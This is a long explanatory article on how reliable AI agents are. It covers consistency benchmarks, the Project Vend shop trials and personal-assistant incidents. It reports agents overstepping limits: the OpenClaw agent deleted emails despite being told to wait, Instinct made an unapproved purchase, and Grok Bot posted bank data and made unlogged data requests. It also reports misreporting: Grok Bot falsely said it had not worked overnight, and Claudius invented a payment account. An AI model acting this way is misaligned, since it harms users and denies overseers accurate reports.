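With five runs, a task scores 1 for no successes or five, 0.36 for one or four, and 0.04 for two or three.

The February 2026 preprint used a different formula. Its estimate of the variance was 5/4 of p(1 − p), and it divided that estimate by p(1 − p). Every task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − 5/4 = −0.25, which the software set to zero. Four readers noticed the mistake, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which accompanies the paper, explains the correction.

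The old score was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same result, so the earlier range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency means that all five results matched on 30% to 75% of tasks. An agent with an old score of 30% would get between 0.33 and 0.55 under the new formula, depending on how its runs split on the other tasks.

In the tracker's version of late November 2026, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, a score of 0.55 means that between 47% and 70% of tasks had mixed results. Even the most consistent agent, at 0.87, had mixed results on between 14% and 20% of tasks.

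#### Reliability and accuracy over time

The preprint covers 14 models and 18 months of development, and counts GPT-5.2 three times, at different reasoning settings. The final paper, which Rabanser and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, covers 15 models and 24 months. It added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. If all four are among the 15, three older entries must have been dropped. The tracker doesn't include any GPT-6 models yet.

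Both versions conclude that accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The newest models were again clearly more accurate, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Agents' results could still have become much more consistent. Outcome consistency is a third of the consistency score, which is a third of the overall score, so it counts for only one ninth of the overall score. The rest of the consistency score depends on things that someone booking a dentist may not care about, such as whether the agent checked the calendar before or after searching for the clinic.

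The tracker's own figures for outcome consistency look more encouraging. Its four most accurate agents (75% to 80% accuracy) average 0.84, compared with 0.69 for the other eleven. The top four probably include some of the newest models, since Princeton reports that every new model made a clear jump in accuracy.

Overall reliability also had less room to rise than accuracy did. The tracker's least accurate agent succeeds only 16.7% of the time but already scores 0.92 for robustness, because an agent that fails most tasks has little accuracy to lose when a tool breaks or a date changes format.

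### Calibration

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it claims 80% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. But good calibration alone isn't enough to identify which results a user should check. An agent that claims 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't distinguish its successes from its failures.

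The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench and mostly got worse on GAIA. One agent in the tracker is 80.0% accurate but has a discrimination score of only 0.54, so its confidence would barely help someone decide which bookings to double-check.

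The predictability score combines both qualities. If c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². An agent with 80% accuracy could get 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84 by claiming 80% confidence every time. The agent with 80.0% accuracy in the tracker gets 0.81, so it would have done better by always claiming 80%. An agent with 50% accuracy that always claimed 50% confidence would get only 0.75, so the score can rise with accuracy even when an agent can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

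### Criticisms and replies

Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures of reliability that were independent of accuracy. They anticipate the objection that better models will become reliable anyway, and reply that only perfect accuracy guarantees this, because two equally accurate but imperfect agents can fail in very different ways. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 did so on the business requests that Li, Ko and colleagues repeated 20 times. But that difference doesn't make the measures independent of accuracy.

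The corrected formula for outcome consistency gives the top score to an agent that always fails and zero to one that succeeds half the time. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents, mainly because it fails so often. Progress on a hard benchmark can therefore lower outcome consistency before raising it. This may also help explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often as consistent as larger ones. They attribute that result to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

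An outside review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objects to the equal weights because a bank would care far more about broken rules than about uneven running costs. It also asks whether some of the measures overlap, and doubts that self-reported confidence and a model acting as judge are dependable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the weights are a choice and advise users to look at the individual measures they care about. They reply similarly to the objection that consistency isn't always desirable, for example in a tool for generating ideas, and they acknowledge the weakness of the automatic judge.

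They also concede that two benchmarks are a narrow sample and that they used only one harness for each. The small number of airline tasks adds to this limitation, because each of the 26 accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy.

Faults in the tests have also affected the results. An agent that solves a task correctly but is graded against a wrong answer key looks overconfident, and most agents' predictability improved once the researchers removed the faulty airline tasks. On GAIA, the Princeton group found that agents could get the answers from a file in their working directory or from copies of the benchmark online. An agent that found an online copy on only some runs could have looked inconsistent for that reason alone. The agents also failed every task with an Excel file because of missing software, and five failures out of five count as perfect consistency. The group fixed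 these problems for the final version and still found the same general trend.

Older models ran at temperature zero, while reasoning models, which are mostly newer, ran at their default temperature. This could have made the newer models look less consistent than they would have at the same temperature as the older ones, but the size of any effect is unknown.

### How many paths an agent takes

The measures of action order in Princeton University's *Methodology* compare only successful runs, so they can't show whether an agent that varies its path is more likely to fail. Two other studies looked at this.

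Mehta's main experiment used 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which the agent has to combine facts from two of ten paragraphs. The agent could search for titles, open a text or give its answer. Ten runs of the same question produced an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 with GPT-5, 3.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 with Llama 3.1 70B.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used tasks closer to an assistant's daily work, such as finding a free hour in a calendar and booking it. Six models attempted each of 19 tasks ten times, with simulated tools that always returned the same data. Depending on the model, the ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences of tools. When two runs differed, they diverged within the first two steps 60% of the time. All the models in both studies are old by late 2026, so the counts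 matter less than the link between inconsistency and errors.

#### Whether disagreement predicts errors

In Mehta's experiment, agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% of the time where they used four or more. Harder questions might cause agents both to use more sequences and to answer wrongly, so Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the average success of all four models and adjusted for it.

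After the adjustment for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5, −0.16 for Llama and near zero for Claude. A correlation of −0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation, so for three of the four models, most of the original pattern was due to difficulty. Mehta suggests that Claude answered too many questions correctly and consistently for a link to appear. The adjustment may also have been too strong, because each model's own results were used to estimate difficulty.

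The adjustment matters less when disagreement between runs serves as a practical warning, because users don't know in advance which requests are hard and disagreement can reveal it. On 100 questions, Mehta compared agreement between runs with the confidence that three of the models stated. On the measure of discrimination that Princeton uses, agreement scored between 0.65 and 0.74, and stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55. When GPT-5 gave an answer only if three runs agreed, its accuracy rose from 79.6% to 88.1%, but it answered only 55% of the questions. Gemini's accuracy barely improved, from 72.2% to 73.4%.

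Agreement between runs doesn't reveal an error that an agent makes every time. Claude used at most two sequences on 61% of the questions it got wrong, so its mistakes often looked as consistent as its correct answers. This is also why a majority vote over three runs added at most two points. Repetition is harder to use for errands, since an agent can't book three appointments to compare them, and the runs would have to stop before the booking.

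Yagubyan also found that 90.2% of runs were correct where the runs used very similar sequences of tools, compared with 61.2% where the sequences were less similar. This comparison doesn't separate easy tasks from hard ones, so difficulty may explain much of the difference.

The agents varied more in the details they gave the tools than in which tools they chose. Yagubyan calls this variation benign because it had no clear link with correctness. That is fair for the wording of a search, but agents also give tools details such as the date and hour of an appointment, and a wrong hour can easily go unnoticed when averaged with dozens of harmless differences in phrasing.

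### A stronger model with steadier results

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) found a much larger improvement than Princeton's overall score suggests. The study gave agents 90 records of failures in online services and had them search the measurements and logs for the component that caused each failure. In one case, a shopping-cart service was producing errors because it could no longer reach the inventory service, and the agent had to name the inventory service.

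The researchers ran GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol three times on every case, in two harnesses that let the model choose its own steps. Luna was right on about 69% of attempts, and Sol on 84% in one harness and 87% in the other. The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points from Luna to Sol, while the share solved on some attempts but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. The share solved on all three attempts therefore rose by 26 to 36 points. Most of Sol's advantage came from cases that Luna sometimes solved.

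Luna's results were about as consistent when it investigated in several steps in these harnesses as when it received selected evidence and answered in a single call. The share of cases with mixed results across runs was similar, and the share it solved at least once was 10 to 11 percentage points higher in the multi-step harnesses.

These figures can be converted to Princeton's scale. If a case has a chance p of success, three runs give mixed results with probability 3p(1 − p), while Princeton's score from five runs averages 1 − (16/5)p(1 − p). Writing U for the share of cases with mixed results in three runs, the expected score is

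1 − (16/15)U

On outcome consistency, Luna would score between 0.62 and 0.66 and Sol about 0.92. The comparable averages in Princeton's tracker are 0.69 for the less accurate agents and 0.84 for the four most accurate. Both studies show an improvement and differ mainly in its size. Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing Bi and colleagues' results with an overall score in which outcome consistency is only a small part.

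Several things could explain the remaining difference. Luna already solved about 85% of the cases at least once, so Sol could improve mainly by solving them more regularly. Many of Princeton's older agents failed most tasks, so their progress could mean solving a task sometimes instead of never, which lowers consistency. Bi and colleagues used fixed records, while Princeton's agents browsed a changing web or talked to simulated customers. They also left both models at their default settings, which avoids the unequal temperatures in the Princeton study.

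The Princeton study followed successive generations of models from three companies, whereas Bi and colleagues compared a weaker and a stronger model that OpenAI released in the same year. The fall in mixed results, from about 30 cases to six or seven, is far too large to be chance, but one pair of models can't establish a trend. Sol's consistency also might not carry over to errands. By the same conversion, GPT-6 Astra's mixed results on ShellBench give a score of about 0.72, well below Sol's 0.92 here, even though Astra is the more capable model. Some of Astra's variation, however, came from the automatic judge.

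## Assistants observed in real use

In most of the experiments so far, mistakes had no real consequences, the request was fairly clear, and each run began from a fresh copy of the task. Reports from real use cover cases involving real money, vague instructions, and agents that work for weeks on accounts that keep changing.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta (work on making AI systems do what people intend), used an agent in OpenClaw to tidy her email. She told it to suggest deletions but do nothing until she approved. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, this had worked for weeks on a small practice inbox. On her real inbox, the agent deleted hundreds of emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to compress the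 earlier conversation to make room, and the compressed version left out her instruction to wait. If she is right, the harness was at fault, and more testing on the small inbox would never have revealed the problem.

The incident can't show how common the failure is, because nobody counted the inboxes that OpenClaw tidied properly. Nobody can rerun it under controlled conditions to check the cause, and Yue wasn't sure whether she had missed older instructions that told the agent to be proactive.

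### Project Vend

The best-documented trial lasted much longer, and its organisers published their own account of it. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems for safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, ordered from wholesalers and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Its instructions were to make a profit. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

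Claudius lost money, mostly through small decisions that needed no business training. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It raised a price in response to demand only once, for citrus fruit, from $2.50 to $2.95. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

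Claudius handled discounts especially poorly. It gave discount codes to people who asked on Slack, let others claim the same reductions afterwards, and gave some items away. One employee asked why it offered staff 25% off when staff made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed that the point was excellent and, after more discussion, announced that it would end the codes. Within days it was offering them again. A test of short, separate tasks would miss this kind of inconsistency, because the agent made a sensible decision but later failed to keep to it.

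Claudius did other parts of the job well, such as quickly finding suppliers for unusual requests, including a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refusing orders for sensitive items. Anthropic thinks that many of the mistakes came from the harness, which gave the agent poor search tools and no proper record of its customers. It attributes the discounts to the model's training as a helpful assistant, which probably made it too willing to agree to requests. Anthropic could not explain why, over two days, the agent claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

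#### The second phase

A second report with the same title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes what changed by December. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, ran the shop. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also required it to look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to New York and London.

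Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale instead of part of it. When Claudius asked permission to treat a customer leniently, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it was a poor check on Claudius's decisions.

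The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, with no clear boundary between the phases. The customers, who were employees, also grew tired of pressing for deals.

People also tested Claudius in other ways. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of a large quantity of onions for January, until someone told them that a 1958 American law, which few shopkeepers would have known about, bans such contracts. Other mistakes were more basic. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire, and the wage was below California's minimum. It also accepted one person's unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted, and as a result announced that a member of staff was the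 new chief executive.

Many of these customers were trying to trick the shop for fun, which makes Claudius look worse than it might with ordinary office workers. It also had human help, which makes it look better. The agent never had access to a payment system for its own purchases, so it had to go through a person to buy anything, and staff had to rescue it from some of its arrangements with customers. The agents and these people together produced the profits in the second phase.

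#### A shop with employees

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a larger successor, Andon Market, a gift and homeware shop in San Francisco. According to the company's blog, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, it signed a three-year lease and let an agent called Luna decide what to do with the space. Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. It also chooses the stock and sets the prices. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports a budget of $100,000 and some early mistakes, including problems with staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders. The excess orders included candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

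A staff schedule is a routine decision like the dentist's appointment, but other people's working hours depend on it. A few bad orders are hard to interpret without knowing how many orders Luna placed, and the agent's own account doesn't resolve this. In *On Running a Real Business*, a page for the shop's website, Luna wrote after 13 days that revenue was growing, but reported broken tools and cost data that conflicted with its intended prices. Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By June, according to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs was running shops and cafés with a lead agent overseeing others that handled purchasing, customers and deliveries.

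### Personal assistants in autumn 2026

By the autumn, several companies were offering agents that act on a person's own accounts. They included Grok Bot from SpaceXAI, Muse from Meta, and Instinct from the start-up Spear Street Technology. A Wall Street Journal report, carried by Mint, describes several users' experiences with them.

#### Bank details in a work chat

Shane Mac, the head of a start-up, had two Grok Bot agents. "Personal CFO" could read his bank accounts, and "Chief of Staff" had access to his company's Slack. One day an employee told him that his bank balances, the costs of a building project and his recurring bills had appeared in a company channel.

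The mistake was in deciding who should see the summary, and there are two accounts of how it happened. In the Journal's account, the agent confused chat groups with similar names, and Mac wrote that it had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, an Austrian news report that draws on his posts, says that Mac had set up a monthly summary for himself alone and that nobody had asked for it to go on Slack. The two agents could talk to each other, and the one with Slack access apparently posted the summary in the executives' channel because of the title "CFO". Colleagues could read the summary for about two hours.

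In both versions the model picked the wrong audience. The harness seems more to blame, because it allowed bank data to reach the company's Slack although Mac thought he had kept the two separate. An unclear instruction contributed only if the Journal's version is right. Grok Bot's bank connections are read-only, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026), so it can't move money. But an agent with read-only access can still repeat what it has read. Mac wrote that the company told him it had fixed the problem.

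#### A swimsuit and a dinner

Annica Benning, who works in communications in San Francisco, returned a swimsuit and asked Instinct to show her alternatives from the same shop. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but she received a purchase confirmation and couldn't cancel the order. By her account, Instinct asks for approval whenever it uses a credit card, but this purchase went through because it used store credit.

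If that is the cause, the main fault was in the harness, which tied approval to a method of payment when it should have tied it to the act of buying. The model also went beyond the request, since she had clearly asked only to see alternatives. *Preference Is Not Permission*, which separates recommending a product from buying it, describes a safeguard for this situation.

While Benning was in New York, Instinct also booked her a dinner on an evening when she already had plans, which she says the agent knew about. Not turning up would have cost $50 a head, but she had the agent cancel, and the restaurant agreed not to charge her. The agent failed to check for a clash, much like the ShellBench agents that offered a clinic times when the user was busy. The model was at fault if it had her plans in view when it booked, and the harness was at fault if it had stored them but not retrieved them.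 The Journal doesn't report which happened. Asking her before booking would have prevented the problem in either case.

#### Incident databases

Organisations also collect such cases in public databases. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*, an Instinct assistant used by the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton sent a harmless email from her account without checking with her. She then disconnected the assistant from her email.

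A second case shows the risk of relying on short summaries. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated description, reports that Instinct continued to access inboxes after users had revoked its access. The AI Incident Database gives a more careful account of what appears to be the same complaint. Three hours after Claire Vo disconnected Instinct from her Google account, it summarised emails that it had copied earlier, but nobody confirmed that it could still read her inbox. The company's decision to keep the copies is a serious privacy problem, but the OECD's wording makes it sound as if an agent broke into an account.

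### Ten million users and a 90% success rate

These are a few cases among a very large number of users. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* reports Mark Zuckerberg's figures for Muse's first month and a half. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had used it, about a quarter of them daily. Over 25% had shopped with it, spending an average of more than $200 per purchase.

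An error rate is the number of failed tasks divided by the number of attempted tasks, and a count of users gives neither. Suppose 2.5 million people each give Muse one task a day. A 1% failure rate would mean 25,000 failures a day, and a 10% rate would mean 250,000. A few newspaper stories would be compatible with either rate. TechRadar's *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue* also provides no error rate. It relays a report that banks have seen agents do more in customers' accounts than the customers asked, but the report gives no count and does not establish any financial losses.

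Retention, the share of people who keep using an assistant, is weak evidence of how reliably it makes decisions. The market-research company Sensor Tower put Muse's retention after 14 days at 23%, compared with an average of 16% for rivals. People may leave because the assistant made mistakes, or because they only wanted to try it. Others may stay with an assistant that often makes mistakes because they find them easy to fix.

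Benning says that her assistant, Instinct, works perfectly 90% of the time. Her estimate can't be combined with Muse's user numbers because it describes a different assistant. It is also one person's impression after about a month, and it depends on what she asked for. Someone who mostly orders taxis should see a higher success rate than someone who mostly books flights. The estimate also leaves out any errors she didn't notice. If Instinct booked a flight when an equally good one was $40 cheaper, she would probably remember it as a success.

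Even if the 90% figure is accurate, people may disagree about whether it is good. It is impressive for a new product that handles such varied errands, but few people would keep a human assistant who got one booking in ten wrong. Benning's two examples involved an unwanted purchase and a possible charge for missing dinner.

### How often people step in

Surveys and usage logs cover many more cases than newspaper reports, but they mostly measure how closely people supervise agents rather than how often the agents are right.

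Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They received 306 responses, 86 of them about agents already in use or on trial with real users. Among the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, the agent followed a sequence that people had laid out in advance. For instance, one agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks.

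The 68% comes from 60 answers, so its margin of error is about 12 points either way. The uncertainty is greater than that because respondents came largely through the researchers' own events and networks, and the teams that agreed to interviews had agents successful enough to talk about. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. The agents also used 2025 models, so today's agents may well take more steps. The teams' reasons for restricting agents are more likely to last. They told interviewers that complex tasks produced more errors and that plans varied unpredictably. Some teams let the agent only read data, or had an engineer carry out its recommendations.

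Many of these teams couldn't have given an error rate either. Fifteen of the 20 had no benchmark of their own and relied on version comparisons, user feedback and monitoring. The insurance team learned of some mistakes only much later, when a payment failed or a patient's approval was delayed.

#### Approving and interrupting

Anthropic has published studies of how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action, but users could switch this off. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which reproduces the main findings of a February 2026 study, reports that about 20% of new users' sessions ran with full automatic approval. According to notes on the same study by jc-aiwiki, the share rose to more than 40% among users with at least 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, the rate at which users interrupted the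 agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

Experienced users seem to check fewer actions in advance and step in when something looks wrong. An interruption doesn't necessarily mean the agent made an error, since the user may have remembered a detail or changed their mind. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work. So interruptions could rise from 5% to 9% even if the agent had become more reliable.

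Long unsupervised runs were rare. The typical turn, meaning the work between two messages from the user, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Because the increase was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, Anthropic infers that existing models could already work more independently than users let them. That may be true for programming, but users who limit a model's independence may also have seen mistakes that the logs don't record as mistakes.

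#### What an approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Resilient Cyber discusses an earlier figure of 93%. These rates measure how often users approve requests, not how often Claude Code's decisions are correct.

Let h be the share of proposed actions that are wrong, d the share of those that the user refuses, and f the share of acceptable actions that the user refuses. The total refusal rate is then

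h·d + (1 − h)·f = 0.03

The approval rate depends on three unknowns: how often the agent proposes a wrong action, how often the user refuses a wrong action, and how often the user refuses a correct one. Two agents with very different error rates can therefore both have a 97% approval rate. If 3% of the proposals are wrong and the user refuses exactly those, no wrong action goes ahead. If 15% are wrong and the user refuses only one in five of those and nothing else, 12% of all proposals are wrong actions that go ahead unnoticed.

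Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many of Claude Code's requests that they stop paying close attention. Auto mode lets Claude Code continue without most of these requests. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure the company tested. The company has an interest in that result, and matching people who have stopped reading is a low standard. Still, most of the requests probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate isn't by itself a sign of carelessness.

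The logs also come from programming, where people can often run tests and restore an earlier version of a file. A sent email or a non-refundable booking is harder to undo.

### How supervision hides errors

Anyone who judges an agent only by the final result will count a success even when a person had to correct its mistake. Shalini Dinesh used Muse to organise her son's 13th birthday party. It texted a release form to each parent, found restaurants that could cater for the guests' allergies and chose party bags. But two of the invited children had the same first name, and Muse merged them into one guest. According to Mint, Dinesh checked the list and corrected it. The mistake is publicly known only because she gave an interview.

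If an agent makes an error on a share e of its tasks and people catch a share d of those errors, the share of tasks that ends badly is

e(1 − d)

If an agent errs on 10% of tasks and its user catches 90% of the errors, only 1% of tasks end with a bad result. If the user stops checking, the rate of bad results rises to 10%, although the agent hasn't changed. The rate can also rise when the model improves. If a new model errs on only 5% of tasks, but its user relaxes and catches only 60% of the errors, the rate doubles from the original 1% to 2%. A rise or fall in reported incidents is therefore poor evidence of whether models have become more or less reliable.

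The checks in Muse protect users, but they will also hide errors in the same way. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that the assistant asks before it sends an email or buys something, and that a separate agent, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. If a user rejects a badly chosen purchase when asked, no faulty order appears in the shop's records. Some purchases also come with free returns, so a wrong item that the user sends back looks like any other return. Meta gives each user a full record of what Muse has done, but somebody has to check it to find out which actions were mistakes.

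Safety checks can cause failures that people then fix. In July 2025, Timothy Lee tested a much older assistant, ChatGPT Agent, on a shopping list of 16 items (Lee 2025, *ChatGPT Agent*). A security monitor blocked the shop's login page because the page belonged to the parent company's website. Lee typed one sentence saying that he wanted to log in, and the agent completed the order without the onions, which would have looked like a normal sale to the shop.

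Some people give up on an assistant while still setting it up, and a count of failed tasks would miss them even though they would be counted as users. Jesse Levey, another of the Journal's interviewees, started entering his three children's activities into Muse but stopped when he realised how many apps and group chats it would need. When he asked Claude for a more powerful agent, it suggested a part-time human household manager.

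Product logs can also be incomplete. UA.News' *Grok Bot sent 31 data access requests without user commands* reports findings by NewCore, which has a commercial interest in them because it sells software for controlling agents. Over five days, Grok Bot agents on two employees' laptops made 31 requests for data from calendars, email and other services without a command from either user. The requests were missing from Grok Bot's logs, and NewCore found them only because its software sat between the agents and the accounts. When one employee asked, the agent replied that it had not worked overnight. Grok Bot's support staff explained that it was designed to look for useful tasks in this way, so the requests weren't malfunctions.

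A company could measure the underlying error rate by having people check a random sample of tasks from beginning to end, including those that the user corrected or abandoned. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already do part of this. A model rates its confidence in each answer, and experts review the doubtful ones. The experts also check a random share of the high-confidence answers, so they can find mistakes that nobody had reported.

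## Exam scores compared with professional work

Few buyers know how often an assistant makes errors on a random sample of its real tasks, so many look at exam scores instead. They assume that a model that answers exam questions like a specialist can also do the specialist's work, and can certainly handle simpler tasks such as managing the specialist's diary.

The assumption that exam scores predict professional performance works fairly well for people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers found the same pattern across many kinds of mental test. An employer can therefore learn something about a candidate's knowledge of a whole subject from an exam that covers a small part of it. People who take the same exam also have similar experience. A newly qualified solicitor has spent years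 reading letters, meeting deadlines and noticing when two documents conflict, even if the exam tested none of this.

Suppose an employer measures exam results and job performance in standard deviations from the average. If the correlation between them is ρ, the best straight-line prediction is

expected job performance = ρ × exam result

If exam scores and job performance have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, a candidate two standard deviations above average in the exam should be about one above average at work. But ρ describes how the two vary among people, so it may not apply to a model. Companies train models on far more textbooks and past papers than any candidate has read, and heavily on problems with checkable answers, so a model could score well without the experience that high-scoring people usually have.

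Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) give an example from Google's own models in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but 1.02 below the human average on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. A correlation of 0.5 between the two tests would have predicted a puzzle score about one standard deviation above average. The example is only an illustration, because it uses just two benchmarks and compares the model with strong mathematicians on AIME but ordinary adults on ARC-AGI-1. The next version, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both.

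### What an exam leaves out

Professional work requires judgements that exams often don't test. An accountancy exam might give a firm's income and expenses and ask for the tax due. An accountant whose client brings in a box of receipts has to notice that one invoice belongs to the following year, ask for the missing mileage log, and realise that the usual rule doesn't apply because the client moved abroad in June. Exam candidates don't normally have to do the first two, because a question has to include every necessary fact and usually leaves out irrelevant ones. The question may test an exception to a rule, but candidates know that each detail is probably there for a reason.

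These skills also matter for routine decisions. An assistant booking a dentist's appointment has to spot a clash and recognise that "keep Fridays free" probably doesn't rule out a Friday appointment for a broken tooth.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known exam for models is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Its first version had 2,700 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks which syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew are closed, according to recent research on a medieval tradition of pronunciation.

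The organisers tried each proposed question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Specialist reviewers then checked the rest. Each question needed one unambiguous answer that a grader could verify easily but nobody could find with a quick search. About 80% of the questions require an exact answer, and the others are multiple choice.

Leading models scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. By September 2026, the highest score in the comparison that accompanies OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* was 65.0% with tools and 59.1% without. On GPQA Diamond, an older set of graduate-level science questions, Astra scored 96.0%, and the five other models listed all scored above 92%. The rise on Humanity's Last Exam shows real progress, but it is exaggerated because the way the questions were selected kept the first scores close to zero.

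The score also has no human equivalent. No single person would get near 60%, because a chemist who can classify a complicated reaction rarely knows medieval Hebrew. Someone who did would have an extraordinary memory and decades of study in dozens of fields, and an employer would reasonably expect that person to handle routine email. A model can get the same score simply because its training covered those fields.

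Phan and colleagues write that a high score would suggest expert-level ability on closed-ended academic questions. They add that it would not, by itself, show that a model can do research independently or has general intelligence, because the exam contains structured problems but no open-ended ones.

### From medical exams to patients

Medicine is a good test of whether exam results carry over, because models have passed tests in the style of medical licensing exams for several years. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used chatbots, one built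 on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

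The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure, and were less likely to name a relevant condition.

The conversations help explain the drop from 95% to about a third. The chatbot mentioned at least one relevant condition in about seven conversations in ten. Roughly 25 percentage points of the drop therefore came from conversations in which it mentioned none, often because people left out symptoms and the chatbot didn't get them by asking. Another 35 points or so came from people failing to pick the right suggestion out of several. A good doctor would have handled both problems by asking further questions and making clear which possibility mattered most.

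The models were also inconsistent. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One chatbot conversation ended with correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other with advice to lie down in a dark room. As in the rewording experiments, users could not know that a slightly different message would have changed the answer.

The trial has two main limits. The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might give more detail and read the reply more carefully. The trial also had no group that texted a doctor, so it can't show how much of the loss would occur with any adviser relying on typed descriptions.

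In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers". A candidate who works out the diagnosis should see that it is missing and choose the new option. On the 68 questions that remained after a clinician's review, accuracy fell for all six models, by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and about 38 for Llama 3.3 70B. The two models designed to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. The drops suggest that the models had partly relied on recognising familiar answers. However, questions with a "none of these" option are often harder for people too, and the study had no human group for comparison.

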